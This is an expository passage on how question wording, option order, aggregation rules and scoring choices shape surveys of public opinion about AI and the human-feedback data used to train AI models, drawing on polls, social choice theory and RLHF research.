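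The Quinnipiac question got the most support of the five, although it mentions a drawback ("even if it slows down AI development"), which would normally reduce support. Many people may not have seen slower development as a drawback. When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options for the pace of AI, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. For these 77%, the phrase may have been another reason to say yes. A drawback that people dislike, such as higher prices, would be a harder test of support.

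Support for slowing down also depends on the format. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an October poll in which 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". In the Anthropic Public Record, only 27% put slowing AI development among the top three things that should happen. That survey was done ten months earlier, so opinion may have shifted. But its respondents could also choose only three measures, from a list that included others such as making companies legally liable for harm, which 47% chose.

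Support for a proposed AI regulator can also depend on the alternatives offered. Harris found 74% support for a bipartisan agency. When Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 33% picked a new federal agency and 48% picked independent experts outside government and industry. As with the two figures for rejoining the European Union, both results can be right. The 74% figure is useful mainly to a legislator choosing between an agency and nothing.

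A question can also make one option attractive by pairing it with an unpopular alternative. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a poll for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed. Voters in both parties thought the American public, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. If those were the only two options, people who would prefer to leave the decision to experts or elected officials probably chose the public.

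None of these percentages measures how much people care. Someone may sincerely want AI regulation but never base a vote on it. In the same Bores poll, AI came last on a list of 13 issues. Navigator Research found that 21% of Americans put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, compared with 61% for inflation and the cost of living.

### Few researchers report testing their questions

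Pollsters can find some of these problems by trying out a questionnaire on a few people first. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 academic papers that used public surveys about AI. In 38 of them, the researchers did not report testing their materials before collecting data, though some may have done so without mentioning it. Only nine papers included materials such as the questionnaire, and without these, readers cannot judge the wording.

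Tahaei and colleagues also ran their own pilot survey in Australia, Chile, Israel, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They consulted five experts, went through the questions with people who knew countries where none of the researchers had lived, and did two small trial runs. They noted that people in Japan could take a request for "stories" about AI to mean either real events or gossip.

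Careful questions could not make up for a narrow sample. Everyone in the pilot spoke fluent English and belonged to the same online recruitment platform, so the roughly 50 participants in Chile could not represent the Chilean public. The researchers point out that they could have advertised the study as covering six continents, which would have been misleading. They also discarded 12 of the 300 responses because they seemed to be AI-generated or copied from the internet.

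### When an AI model conducts the interview

One question in that pilot was what people would want an AI system to do for them if they had a magic wand. Anthropic later asked far more people a similar question, in interviews conducted by its own model, Claude. In one week of December 2025, it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to take part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes the answers of the 80,508 people who did, in 159 countries and 70 languages.

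According to Anthropic's description of the tool, Claude drafts the questions for such studies, and researchers revise and approve them. In this study, people were first asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, then whether it had ever taken a step towards that vision. They were also asked whether AI could develop in ways contrary to their vision or values. Claude adapted its follow-up questions to each person's answers.

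The words "for you" in the interview question probably affected the answers. Only 9% of interviewees had societal transformation, a category that includes curing disease, as their main hope. In the Public Record, where people saw a list of hopes for AI, curing disease came first. The samples also differed, since the interviewees were Claude users around the world and the Public Record surveyed Americans in general. But a question about what AI could do for you invites a personal answer, while a list reminds people of cancer research even if they would not have thought of it themselves.

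The follow-up questions changed the answers recorded. Many people first talked about productivity, and Claude asked what achieving it would make possible for them. A wish to automate emails then became a wish to spend more time with family. Anthropic reasonably treats the later answer as the underlying hope, but almost any practical wish leads to family, health or money if an interviewer keeps asking what it is for. Someone deciding which features to build might learn more from the first answer.

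Claude then sorted the interviews into categories, giving each person one main hope but as many concerns as they had raised. Under these rules, the most common hope, doing better work, got 19%, and the most common concern, unreliability, got 27%. The Public Record has the same mismatch. The counting rule matters a lot. Learning was the main hope of 8% of people, but in a second analysis, 33% discussed it as a benefit somewhere in the interview. For saving time, the figures were 11% and 50%. The two analyses used slightly different categories, but that probably doesn't explain gaps this large.

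Anthropic found that hopes and fears often went together. For example, people who valued emotional support from AI were three times more likely to fear becoming dependent on it. Anthropic acknowledges that the interview may have encouraged this by asking first for a positive vision and then for concerns that would run counter to it. But it argues that the interview cannot fully explain the link, because the link would then be about equally strong on every topic, and it ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 times.

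This argument is weaker than it seems, because an interview can influence answers on some topics more than others. If you have just described AI as a source of comfort and are asked what could go wrong with that vision, the question leads you quite directly to dependence. If you hope to start a business with AI's help, the same question might make you think of high prices or unreliable software before other people's jobs. The link was in fact weakest for economic hopes and fears. Asking a random half of participants about their concerns first would show how much the order contributed.

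The participants had also found AI useful enough to keep using it and were willing to talk about it. Anthropic classed 67% of them as positive about AI overall. Two surveys of the general public suggest that such a sample underrepresents people who are worried about AI, and inviting another 80,000 Claude users would not correct this. In the Public Record, 54% of people who used AI at work every day were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who never did. Navigator Research found that frequent users were more often hopeful than anxious (40% to 26%), while people who used AI rarely or never were more often anxious than hopeful (58% to 11%).

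The answers may also be biased because the interviewer was the product being discussed. One participant in South Korea, describing the loss of a friend, said they had talked more "with you" than with that friend. People may be more polite about a product when it is asking the questions, or they may be franker than with a stranger. Randomly assigning people to answer the same opening questions in an AI interview, a human interview or a written form would help to show which.

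Some evidence suggests that conversation produces more detailed answers. *Dynamic Surveys* (Lei, Ladenburg and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Xiao and colleagues in which surveys run by a chatbot drew more relevant and specific answers than conventional ones. The system presented in *Dynamic Surveys* uses GPT-4o to write one follow-up question for each person, groups the answers into themes as they arrive, and asks participants to rate and rank the themes. In a trial with 93 students, participants reported giving more thoughtful answers than on traditional survey platforms. This evidence is weaker because participants judged their own answers and only 44 of them completed the feedback survey.

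One exchange from that study shows how a follow-up question can focus on one part of an answer. A student wrote that some engineering courses were good and matched the industry's needs, while others were outdated. GPT-4o asked which courses were outdated and what should be added, and the student named AI and language-processing courses. The second answer is more useful to someone revising the curriculum. But if GPT-4o had asked which courses were good, the record would have contained specific praise, even though the student's opinion would have been the same.

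### Open questions and closed lists

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the interviews with Claude users nine months earlier, only 7% raised existential risk. Different people took part at different times, but the form of the question probably accounts for much of the gap. A closed question records whether people share a concern once somebody mentions it, while an open question records whether it is among the first things they think of.

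*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) studied open answers from the 1,500 participants in PRISM, a dataset that also contains sliders and ratings of responses. Participants wrote two to five sentences telling an AI model how to behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, appearing in 49% of answers, and every other value appeared in less than a quarter. People who didn't mention truthfulness may still want it, because the average answer was only 40 words and people probably wrote down whatever came to mind first and left out what seemed obvious.

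Open answers show what people mean. Some participants who asked for truth wanted facts from reliable sources or expert consensus. Others wanted every side of an argument so they could decide for themselves, and some wanted unpopular views they thought AI models suppressed. All of them could give "factual" the maximum score on a slider. People also set conditions that a choice between two responses cannot record, such as that the AI should never sound human unless asked to.

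But open questions can suggest answers too. PRISM asked for "characteristics, personality traits or features", which may have prompted some of the requests for politeness and friendliness. It also gave professional assistance and storytelling as examples of contexts, and participants often mentioned them in their answers.

The researchers then had to turn the text into numbers. They used a list of values from earlier research, added two categories and changed three. A second person independently coded a tenth of the answers. They measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which compares how often two coders agree with how often they would agree by chance:

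κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two human coders scored 0.49. Coders who agreed on 80% of answers when chance would produce 60% agreement would score 0.5. An AI model scored 0.55 against the first coder on the same answers, but that coder had seen the model's results before finishing, which could have raised the score. The model also applied the categories more broadly, so it would have reported higher percentages for the same text.

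One category, AI that advances a position or tries to influence users, bears on whether an AI assistant should give its own view on contested political matters. Of the participants, 265 rejected such AI and 12 wanted it. A question-setter could accurately report either that opponents outnumbered supporters by 22 to 1 or that only 18% of participants objected, because about four-fifths of participants did not raise the subject. The category also combines objections to biased information with a wish to make one's own decisions. Someone could hold either view and still want to hear an assistant's opinion when they ask for it.

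### Replacing respondents with a language model

Interviewing people is slow and expensive, so some researchers ask a language model to answer as those people would. In *silicon sampling*, a program writes thousands of short profiles, each giving a person's age, race, party and so on, and the model answers a survey question once for each profile. Researchers then combine the answers to estimate how a real sample of people would respond.

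For *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) created 5,441 profiles to match the size of a 2020 survey of American voters. They had three models answer ten of the survey's questions for these profiles. The models' answers often varied much less than real people's. On racial diversity and drug addiction, GPT-4.1-mini gave nearly the same answer for every profile. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, often repeated a single socially acceptable answer. A larger version of Llama chose both extremes too often on several questions where people had preferred a middle option.

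The researchers measured the gap between real and simulated answers with *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is 0 when two sets of percentages are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. If P and Q are the two sets and M is their average, it is:

D(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

Low scores can be misleading. If real people split 50%, 30% and 20% between three options and every simulated person chooses the first, the score is only about 0.31, even though the simulation shows none of their disagreement.

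Chapala and colleagues found that rewording the questions changed the simulated answers. In one method, they removed judgemental words, asked what "this respondent" would think instead of "you", and asked about policies rather than groups where possible. Of the four methods they tested, this one brought the answers closest to the real survey. Reversing the meaning of a question had mixed effects. Telling the model that there were no right answers and that nobody would judge it, a standard way to encourage honesty in people, tended to make the answers more uniform and did not consistently bring them closer to the real ones. A wording that works well for people may therefore not work for a simulation, and vice versa.

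The researchers could tell which wording was best only because they already had the real answers. A new question has no real answers to compare with, and each wording may produce different simulated opinions. Testing another wording on a model also costs very little, far less than surveying a real sample. Someone who wants a particular result could test a hundred versions in an afternoon and publish the one that suits them best.

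A close match with past surveys is therefore weak evidence that simulated respondents would match people's answers to a new question. All three models came out years after the 2020 survey, so they may have been trained on its results. The 2020 questions also covered subjects such as climate change and gun control, on which party and ideology strongly predict a person's answer. Anthropic found that AI divides Americans much less along these lines. Job loss worried 67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans, a smaller gap than the one between people who use AI at work every day and those who never do. The simulated profiles included party, ideology and church attendance, but not AI use.

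Even an accurate total can hide errors about individuals and groups. *AlignSurvey* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) asked models to predict from a person's profile whether their attitude on a topic was positive, neutral or negative. General-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were right 28% to 45% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing. Training on survey data raised accuracy to 55% to 57%. The paper also found that general-purpose models were particularly unreliable for under-represented groups, whose views a question-setter is least able to check from memory or common sense.

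Newer models may imitate people better, but they still cannot be used to measure opinions that people have not yet formed. In December 2025, 7% of Americans put AI among their top five issues for the president and Congress. Navigator Research polled Americans again and found that the share had risen to 21% by October 2026.

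## Can a change of presentation alone reverse a collective decision?

When a new wording changes a survey result, it is often unclear whether people changed their views or only their answers. *Social choice theory*, the mathematical study of rules for combining preferences, avoids this problem by fixing each person's preferences and varying only the presentation. Even then, the collective result can reverse, and under many rules a question-setter can cause the reversal in several ways. How much this matters in practice depends on each proof's assumptions about respondents.

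### The order of the options

In *approval voting*, people approve as many options as they like, and the option with the most approvals wins. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou (2026), in *Anchor-proofness in Voting*, study what happens when people judge each option against those they have already seen. In their model, each voter has a fixed ranking of the options and a fixed view of which ones are acceptable. Voters see the options one at a time, approve an option only if it is acceptable and better than every earlier one, and cannot take an approval back. The best option so far is the *anchor* that later options have to beat.

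Suppose five residents are choosing between two neighbourhood projects, a and b. Two prefer a, three prefer b, and all five find both acceptable.

| What the residents see first | Approvals for a | Approvals for b | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own favourite | 2 | 3 | b |
| Project a | 5 | 3 | a |
| Project b | 2 | 5 | b |

If everyone sees project a first, its two supporters approve it and then reject b as worse. The other three residents approve a because they have not yet seen anything better, and then approve b too. Project a wins by five approvals to three, although most residents prefer b.

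The same could happen in the invented vote on whether an AI assistant should give its own view on contested political matters, where 54 of 100 people put the assistant's own view first and 46 put a balanced account first. Suppose all 100 find the balanced account acceptable. If people see their favourites first, the assistant's own view wins by 54 to 46. If they all see the balanced account first, the balanced account wins by 100 to 54. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou prove that order cannot change the winner if the leading option has more first places than any rival has people who find it acceptable. Here, that condition would hold only if no more than seven of the 54 people who favour the assistant's own view also found the balanced account acceptable.

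Switching to another approval-based rule doesn't solve the problem. Their main theorem shows that the only rules immune to order in every case are *constant* ones, which produce the same winners whatever people approve. Any other rule gives different results for some two sets of ballots. If we replace the ballots in one set with those in the other, one voter at a time, the result must change at some step. The voter whose ballot we replace at that step is pivotal, meaning that their old and new ballots lead to different results when everyone else's ballots stay fixed.

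The two ballots must also have at least one option in common. If they don't, a ballot that approves everything on both must give a different result from at least one of them, and can be paired with that one. If the shared option is the voter's favourite, an organiser can produce either ballot by showing its options from worst to best, ending with the favourite, and then showing everything else. Each option on the ballot beats whatever came before it, and nothing afterwards can beat the favourite. The order of presentation can therefore change the result while the voter's preferences stay the same.

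The proof needs only one voter with this bias. But the theorem shows only that order matters for some combinations of preferences, and it may not matter for others. For example, if people find only their favourite acceptable, every order produces the same ballots.

An organiser who wants to exploit the bias also has to know which order to show the options in. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou look for a safe order, one that does at least as well for the organiser as every other order whatever the voters prefer, and better in some cases. They prove that under approval voting, an organiser who knows nothing about the voters has no safe order. A little information can be enough, however. If the organiser learns from a pilot that everyone finds option a acceptable and that exactly one person objects to each of the other options, showing option a first to everyone guarantees that it gets every approval,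 which no other option can. OpenAI's 2025 study collected similar information when it asked participants to mark unacceptable responses before ranking any.

The result about uninformed organisers is less reassuring than it sounds, because it is about finding one order that is at least as good as all the others. In the same model, moving an option to the front of the list while keeping the others in the same order never loses it an approval and never gives one to a rival. So an organiser who wants option a to win can help it without knowing anything about the voters.

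There is good evidence that people judge options against earlier ones. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou cite a 2025 study by Radbruch and Schiprowski in which evaluators saw a nearly random set of candidates. Evaluators rated a candidate lower when the other candidates they saw were better. Researchers have found similar contrast effects in speed dating, criminal sentencing and housing choices.

The assumption that people reject everything worse than the best option so far is much less plausible. Anthropic's public constitution exercise allows a rough check, because participants judged proposed rules one at a time and cast about 38 votes each. In a random order, the chance that the *n*th rule is the best so far is 1/*n*, and these chances add up to about 4.2 over 38 rules. If participants had behaved like the voters in the model, they would have agreed with about four rules each, even if they found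 all of them acceptable. But half of the rules scored above 0.70 on group-aware consensus, which takes roughly 84% agreement in each of the two groups. People evidently did not treat the rules as competing with each other. The model fits better where options compete for the same money or place, although even there people can often read the whole list before choosing.

### Adding an option that has no chance of winning

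Under the Borda rule, adding an option that nobody ranks first can change the winner, as the refusal did in the earlier ranking of three responses. Suppose three people rank A first, B second and C third, while two people rank B first, C second and A third. Borda scores can be calculated by giving an option one point each time a person ranks it above another. With only A and B on the list, A wins 3 points to 2. The table shows the points when C is added.

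| Option | Points from the three A supporters | Points from the two B supporters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 |

B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The two B supporters rank C between B and A, so each now gives B two more points than A instead of one. The three A supporters rank C last, so each gives both A and B one extra point. Every further copy of C would add five points to B and only three to A, so with two copies in total B would lead by 12 to 9.

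Someone could defend this outcome by arguing that adding C reveals relevant information, namely that two people rank A last and nobody ranks B last. That argument is good if the group might really adopt C, but much weaker if the question-setter added C to influence the choice between A and B, or if C is a reworded version of an option already on the list.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule can avoid the problem entirely without a serious cost. If a rule for ranking three or more options always produces a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options using only people's preferences between those two, it must copy one person's ranking. The Copeland rule, for example, picks A from this list because A wins both its head-to-head contests. But if majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, removing C makes A the winner and removing A makes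 B the winner.

RLHF can have the same problem, because standard reward learning orders responses by their Borda scores when the data contain *hidden context*. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Hidden context is anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. If raters with different values compare the same responses, the training data show only how often each response won.

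Suppose the five people above are raters, and A, B and C are responses to one prompt. If they compare only A and B, A wins 60% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a reward 0.41 above B's. If they also compare both responses with C, while giving the same answers about A and B, the best-fitting rewards put B about 0.31 above A. With β = 10, as in an earlier example, training makes A about 58 times more likely relative to B in the first case and about 21 times less likely in the second.

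The theorem assumes that the developer has unlimited comparisons, uses a fully flexible reward model and picks pairs at random, none of which is quite true in practice. If C appears in more of the comparisons than the other responses, for instance, it has more influence on their rewards. Real reward models also score every response with one shared set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, with a simple reward model of this kind, a response can get the lower reward even if every rater prefers it, because fitting the other comparisons matters more to the overall result. So relaxing the assumptions doesn't necessarily make the choice of comparisons less important.

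Duplicates are a particular risk with language models, which can easily produce ten paraphrases of one answer. In a proof in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) with three responses, A, B and C, adding an exact copy of A changes the Borda winner from B to C. A developer can merge exact copies, but merging near-copies requires deciding how similar two responses must be to count as the same.

Public leaderboards provide some evidence of this effect outside the theory. On the website LMArena, people compare answers from two anonymous AI models, and the site turns their votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry formula. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, recalculated the ranking from about 100,000 votes with and without each family of related models. Including a family moved other models by one to four places relative to one another. Removing the same number of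 votes at random reproduced only part of this movement. On this evidence, the effect is real but modest, at least when nobody has chosen the models in order to produce it.

The hidden context can also be the question raters were asked. A public dataset from Anthropic combines comparisons in which raters chose the more helpful response with others in which they chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, the model trained on harmlessness for 3.7%, and the combined model for 25.1%. The halves also contain different conversations, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference. But the combined model receives no information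 about which question a rater was answering, so the number of comparisons collected under each instruction partly determines how it weighs helpfulness against harm.

### Splitting an issue into questions

Many collective decisions consist of several linked questions. *Judgment aggregation* is the study of how a group can reach consistent judgements on such questions based on its members' own judgements (List, 2008). Its best-known problem is the *discursive dilemma*. Suppose three people agree that an AI assistant should share its political views if users want to hear them and sharing them would not distort elections.

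| Participant | Do users want to hear them? | Would elections be safe? | Should the assistant give its views? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The assistant therefore gives its views if the question-setter asks about the conditions and works out the conclusion, but not if the question-setter asks only about the conclusion. Both methods are defensible, since the first produces a decision with reasons and the second follows what most people want to happen. The group could vote on which method to use, but that vote might also depend on presentation. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou mention an experiment in which framing the issue positively or negatively reversed people's preferences between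 such procedures.

Two sets of questions that collect exactly the same information can still produce different results. Suppose Ana now wants the assistant to give its views on both national and local elections, Ben only on national ones, and Carla only on local ones. A question-setter could ask about each kind of election, or ask about one kind and then whether the same rule should apply to both. In every version, a person's two answers fully determine their position.

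| Questions | Majority answers | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| National elections? Local elections? | Yes, yes | Speak on both, as Ana wants |
| National elections? Same rule for both? | Yes, no | Speak on national only, as Ben wants |
| Local elections? Same rule for both? | Yes, no | Speak on local only, as Carla wants |

All three people hold the same views throughout, and all three questionnaires look fair. Yet whoever chooses between them also chooses whose position wins.

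Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008), in *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, argue that a good rule for combining judgements should have *translation invariance*, meaning that restating the issue in equivalent terms should not change the collective judgement. Some reasonable rules meet this condition, such as adopting the complete position with the most supporters and letting a chairperson's position decide any tie.

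But Cariani and colleagues show that if the group must answer every question, translation invariance conflicts with *anonymity*, the principle that it should not matter who holds which view. In the example, Ana, Ben and Carla each hold a different position, and each questionnaire favours a different one. A rule that treats the three people equally and gives the same result on every questionnaire has no basis for choosing any of their positions. The only position left is that the assistant should speak on neither kind of election, which none of them wants.

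Cariani and colleagues avoid the conflict by letting the group leave some questions unanswered. Ana, Ben and Carla all agree that the assistant should speak on at least one kind of election, so they could record only that. A developer would still have to decide which kind, but could not present that decision as the group's.

A question-setter has even more influence if they can change the issues as well as restate them. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each want the assistant to add exactly one safeguard when it gives a political opinion. Ana wants a warning, Ben wants a list of sources and Carla wants a summary of opposing views. If the question-setter asks about each safeguard separately, the group rejects all three by 2 to 1, and the assistant gives its opinion with no safeguard. But everyone says yes if the question is whether to add any safeguard.

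Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, identifies two conditions central to preventing this kind of reversal. The first is *independence*: the collective answer to each question depends only on people's answers to that question. The second is that the group must respect any consensus, including an implicit one that follows from people's views on other questions. Majority voting on each safeguard meets the first condition but breaks the second, because it discards the unanimous wish for a safeguard. Dietrich proves that, for almost every set of questions, the only rules that meet both conditions copy one person's judgements.

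These proofs assume that people have a complete and consistent set of views and answer every version of the questions in line with it, but real participants often don't. The experiments with "forbid" and "allow" suggest that simply reversing a question can change the answer. Asking whether the same rule should apply to both kinds of election might also prompt people to think about even-handedness, as the paired questions about American and communist reporters did in 1948. A change of questionnaire can therefore affect both people's answers and how the rule combines them, and the two effects could reinforce each other or cancel out.

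Sets of rules for AI models raise the same difficulty, because people vote on each principle separately but the model must follow all of them together. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) object that the process in *Collective Constitutional AI* has no formal guarantees and does not draw on established results from social choice theory. They propose treating the choice of a constitution as *multi-winner voting*, in which the candidates are principles and the winning set becomes the constitution.

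The rule for picking the set would matter a great deal. Suppose a constitution has room for ten principles. Sixty people support one list of ten, and the other forty support ten others. Choosing the ten most popular principles gives the larger group all ten places. A proportional rule gives the larger group six places and the smaller group four. If the two groups are the clusters used by group-aware consensus, it admits none of the twenty principles, because each has support from only one group.

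Bachmann and colleagues propose a framework but have not tested it with participants. Multi-winner voting would make the principle of fairness explicit, and theorists could then prove what it guarantees. But the organisers would still decide what counts as one principle. If they merged the smaller group's ten statements into two, a proportional rule could give that group at most two places in the winning set. The winning principles could also contradict each other, for example if six required neutrality and four required the assistant to take a position.

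### Turning labels into numbers

Votes and comparisons don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit when the assistant mentions the grant, and 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning it raises the average benefit by 3.2 points, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, so RLHF trains the assistant not to mention it.

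No method can reliably correct this with comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons do not always contain enough information to rank options by average benefit. In a simulation, they made the top fifth of the options worth double to half of the raters and nothing to the other half, which left each option's average value unchanged. The learned scores still followed the Borda rule and put these options below many others that were worth less on average. Halpern and colleagues describe possible remedies, such as collecting two comparisons from each person or recording how long people take to choose, but their proofs rely on further assumptions about the structure of people's preferences.

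Ratings let people give a high score to something they care about a lot, but the average depends on the numbers that the question-setter assigns to the labels. Suppose three people rate two responses on a scale with five labels, scored from 1 to 5. The first response gets 3, 3 and 3, and the second gets 1, 1 and 5, so the first has the higher average, by 3 to 2.33. If the question-setter scores the top label as 9 instead of 5, the second wins by 3.67 to 3, even though the labels are in the same order and everyone has ticked the same boxes.

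Whether this change is legitimate depends on what the labels mean. If "excellent" only means better than "good", then scoring it 9 is as defensible as scoring it 5, and comparing averages can't show which response people prefer. If each step on the scale stands for the same increase in value, only evenly spaced scores are legitimate. Converting those scores from 1–5 to 0–100 changes the averages to 50 and 33.3 but keeps the first response ahead. The table lists some comparisons that remain valid under different assumptions.

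| What the ratings show | Comparisons that are meaningful |
|---|---|
| Each person's own order of the options | Which response a person prefers, and how many people prefer each |
| An order, with labels that mean the same to everyone | Medians, and the share of people at or above a given label |
| Equal steps, of the same size for everyone | Average differences between responses that the same people rated |
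| Equal steps of the same size, and a zero that means "no value" to everyone | Statements such as "twice as good on average" |

The third row requires people to use the scale in similar ways, which is a strong assumption. In the example, two people each put the first response two steps ahead, and one person puts the second response two steps ahead, so the first leads by two steps in total. If the third person's steps are worth three times as much as the others', the second response leads by two instead.

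Evenly spaced numbers on the screen may encourage people to treat the steps as equal, so averaging slider ratings is easier to defend than averaging verbal labels. But a single strong rating can still decide the result. Suppose three people rate a criterion 10, −4 and −4 on the scale that OpenAI used. The average is 0.67, which suggests that responses should meet the criterion. If the 10 is counted as 7 instead, the average is −0.33, which suggests that responses should avoid it.

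The median, or middle rating, is −4 in both cases. Bachmann and colleagues suggest using medians for decisions about numerical thresholds to limit the influence of outliers and strategic voting. Suppose five people propose maximum error rates of 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 20% for an AI system. The average is 5.6% and the median is 2%. If the last person asks for 50% instead, the average rises to 11.6% but the median stays at 2%. But the median also fails to reflect sincere strong feelings. In the college example, the high-income majority's preference would prevail however much the grant mattered to everyone else.

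Sometimes one response has the higher average under any scoring that keeps the labels in order. This happens when the share of people who rate it at or above each label is never smaller than the other response's share, and is larger for at least one label. Neither of the responses rated 3, 3, 3 and 1, 1, 5 meets this condition, because the first has a larger share at or above 3 and the second has a larger share at 5. Checking the condition requires the full distribution of ratings, which a published average or a single cut-off does not provide.

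## When is influencing an answer legitimate, and when is it manipulation?

Someone always has to choose the wording of a question, the order of the options and the scores assigned to the labels. Each of these choices can change a collective decision, so influence alone does not make an instrument wrong. Calling it manipulative requires some idea of what it should have recorded instead. That could be a preference the respondent already had, one they formed while answering, or one they would reach after learning more. It could also depend on the job the developer gave the respondent.

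### A preference that exists before the question

The simplest view is that people have a true preference before anyone asks, and manipulation is anything that makes the recorded preference differ from it. This view works well for some tasks. Ghafouri and colleagues think raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better than another. If a confusing screen leads raters to pick a garbled reply over a correct one, everyone can agree that the record is wrong and that the raters preferred the correct reply.

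They are less confident about open-ended or value-laden judgements, where even well-informed people may have no settled opinion on a question they have never considered. There may then be no existing opinion for the recorded answer to differ from.

The definition also misclassifies cases in which a true preference exists. A faulty slider can move the recorded answer away from that preference without anyone having manipulated the respondent. In 1971 the psychologists Edward Jones and Harold Sigall described a procedure in which researchers attach people to a fake lie detector so that they admit opinions they would otherwise hide. If it works, the recorded answers become more accurate, even though the researchers have tricked the participants.

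### Changing the answer but not the values

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues claim that they changed how people chose between clips in their driving game without altering anyone's *reward function*, the technical term for what a person values. This claim depends on the idea that people have fixed preferences.

This is credible within the game, because participants learned what each move, coin and goal was worth before they compared any clips, and the researchers used the same points to calculate which clip each rule favoured. The researchers also considered whether their interventions had only taught people the points more thoroughly, and they report evidence against this. But the values stayed fixed because the researchers had supplied them. Participants judged clips by a scoring system they had just learned, and the researchers did not ask whether they cared about coins.

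Let *v* be what a person values and *q* the question, so the recorded answer is a function f(v, q). In the game, the researchers know *v*, so if a new question changes the answers, they can attribute the change to how people apply their values. In a political dispute, where values are contested, the researchers do not know *v*, and *v* may itself depend on *q*.

Suppose 46 of 100 raters choose a balanced account of a political issue over an assistant's own view when asked which they prefer, but 58 choose it when asked which would be better for a divided country. Two explanations could produce these same percentages. Perhaps the additional twelve people kept the same values and answered a different question, much as someone can have a favourite film without thinking it the best one. The developer would then have two sound measurements of different constructs. Or perhaps the words "divided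 country" gave them a reason that they then adopted as their own, in which case the question changed what it was supposed to measure.

So the claim does not automatically carry over, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues are cautious about it. They describe human feedback on language models as closer to survey measurement than to observing stable preferences. Refusing to intervene would not guarantee that values stay fixed either. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that most AI systems will affect people's preferences whether or not their designers intend it, and that leaving this influence out of the model does not remove it.

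The reason for the influence matters too. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that even a developer who knew exactly how people choose might want them to use a different rule, because an algorithm could then learn from fewer answers. This is harmless when the choices are about coins, but when they involve contested values, which part of a person's view counts would depend on the algorithm's technical requirements.

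They also suggest using the same technique to collect separate datasets under different rules, which is easier to defend. For example, someone can sincerely believe that winning a lottery is a better outcome than losing and that deciding to buy the ticket was a mistake. A developer who records the two kinds of judgment separately learns more than either record would show alone.

### A preference formed while answering

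If people build preferences as they answer, no question is neutral, and we can judge only the procedure. Revel and Pénigaud give the example of secret and public voting. A secret ballot protects people from pressure, while a public one makes them accountable for their choice. The two methods can produce different results, and neither result is more truly the will of the group.

Choosing a frame can be manipulative even though some frame is unavoidable. A surgeon has to describe an operation as having either a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, or at least mention one of them first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) illustrates the point with a crowded subway carriage, where passengers cannot help bumping into each other. Jones, who is on his way to a job interview, is still at fault if he deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out of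 the door just as it closes. Likewise, a question-setter who has to use some verb is still responsible for choosing one in order to get a particular majority.

Revel and Pénigaud think some procedures are better than others. They call a picture of the collective will "reasonable" if it responds to real changes in what people want, helps people to understand themselves as a group, and makes no claim to be infallible. A poll that offers only favourable answers fails the first criterion, because it would record approval whatever people thought. But questions worded with "forbid" and "allow" can produce opposite majorities even though both would register a change in opinion, so that criterion can't determine which wording to use.

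Another weakness of judging only the procedure is that an organiser can follow a published procedure faithfully and still give participants only one side's arguments. To object to that, we need some standard for what participants should have heard.

### What people would say after discussion

Supporters of deliberation think a survey should measure what people would say once they had relevant information and had considered other views. The political scientist James Fishkin developed *deliberative polls* to estimate this "considered judgment" by surveying people before and after they learn about an issue and discuss it. On this view, unprepared answers are less reliable, so some influence is required.

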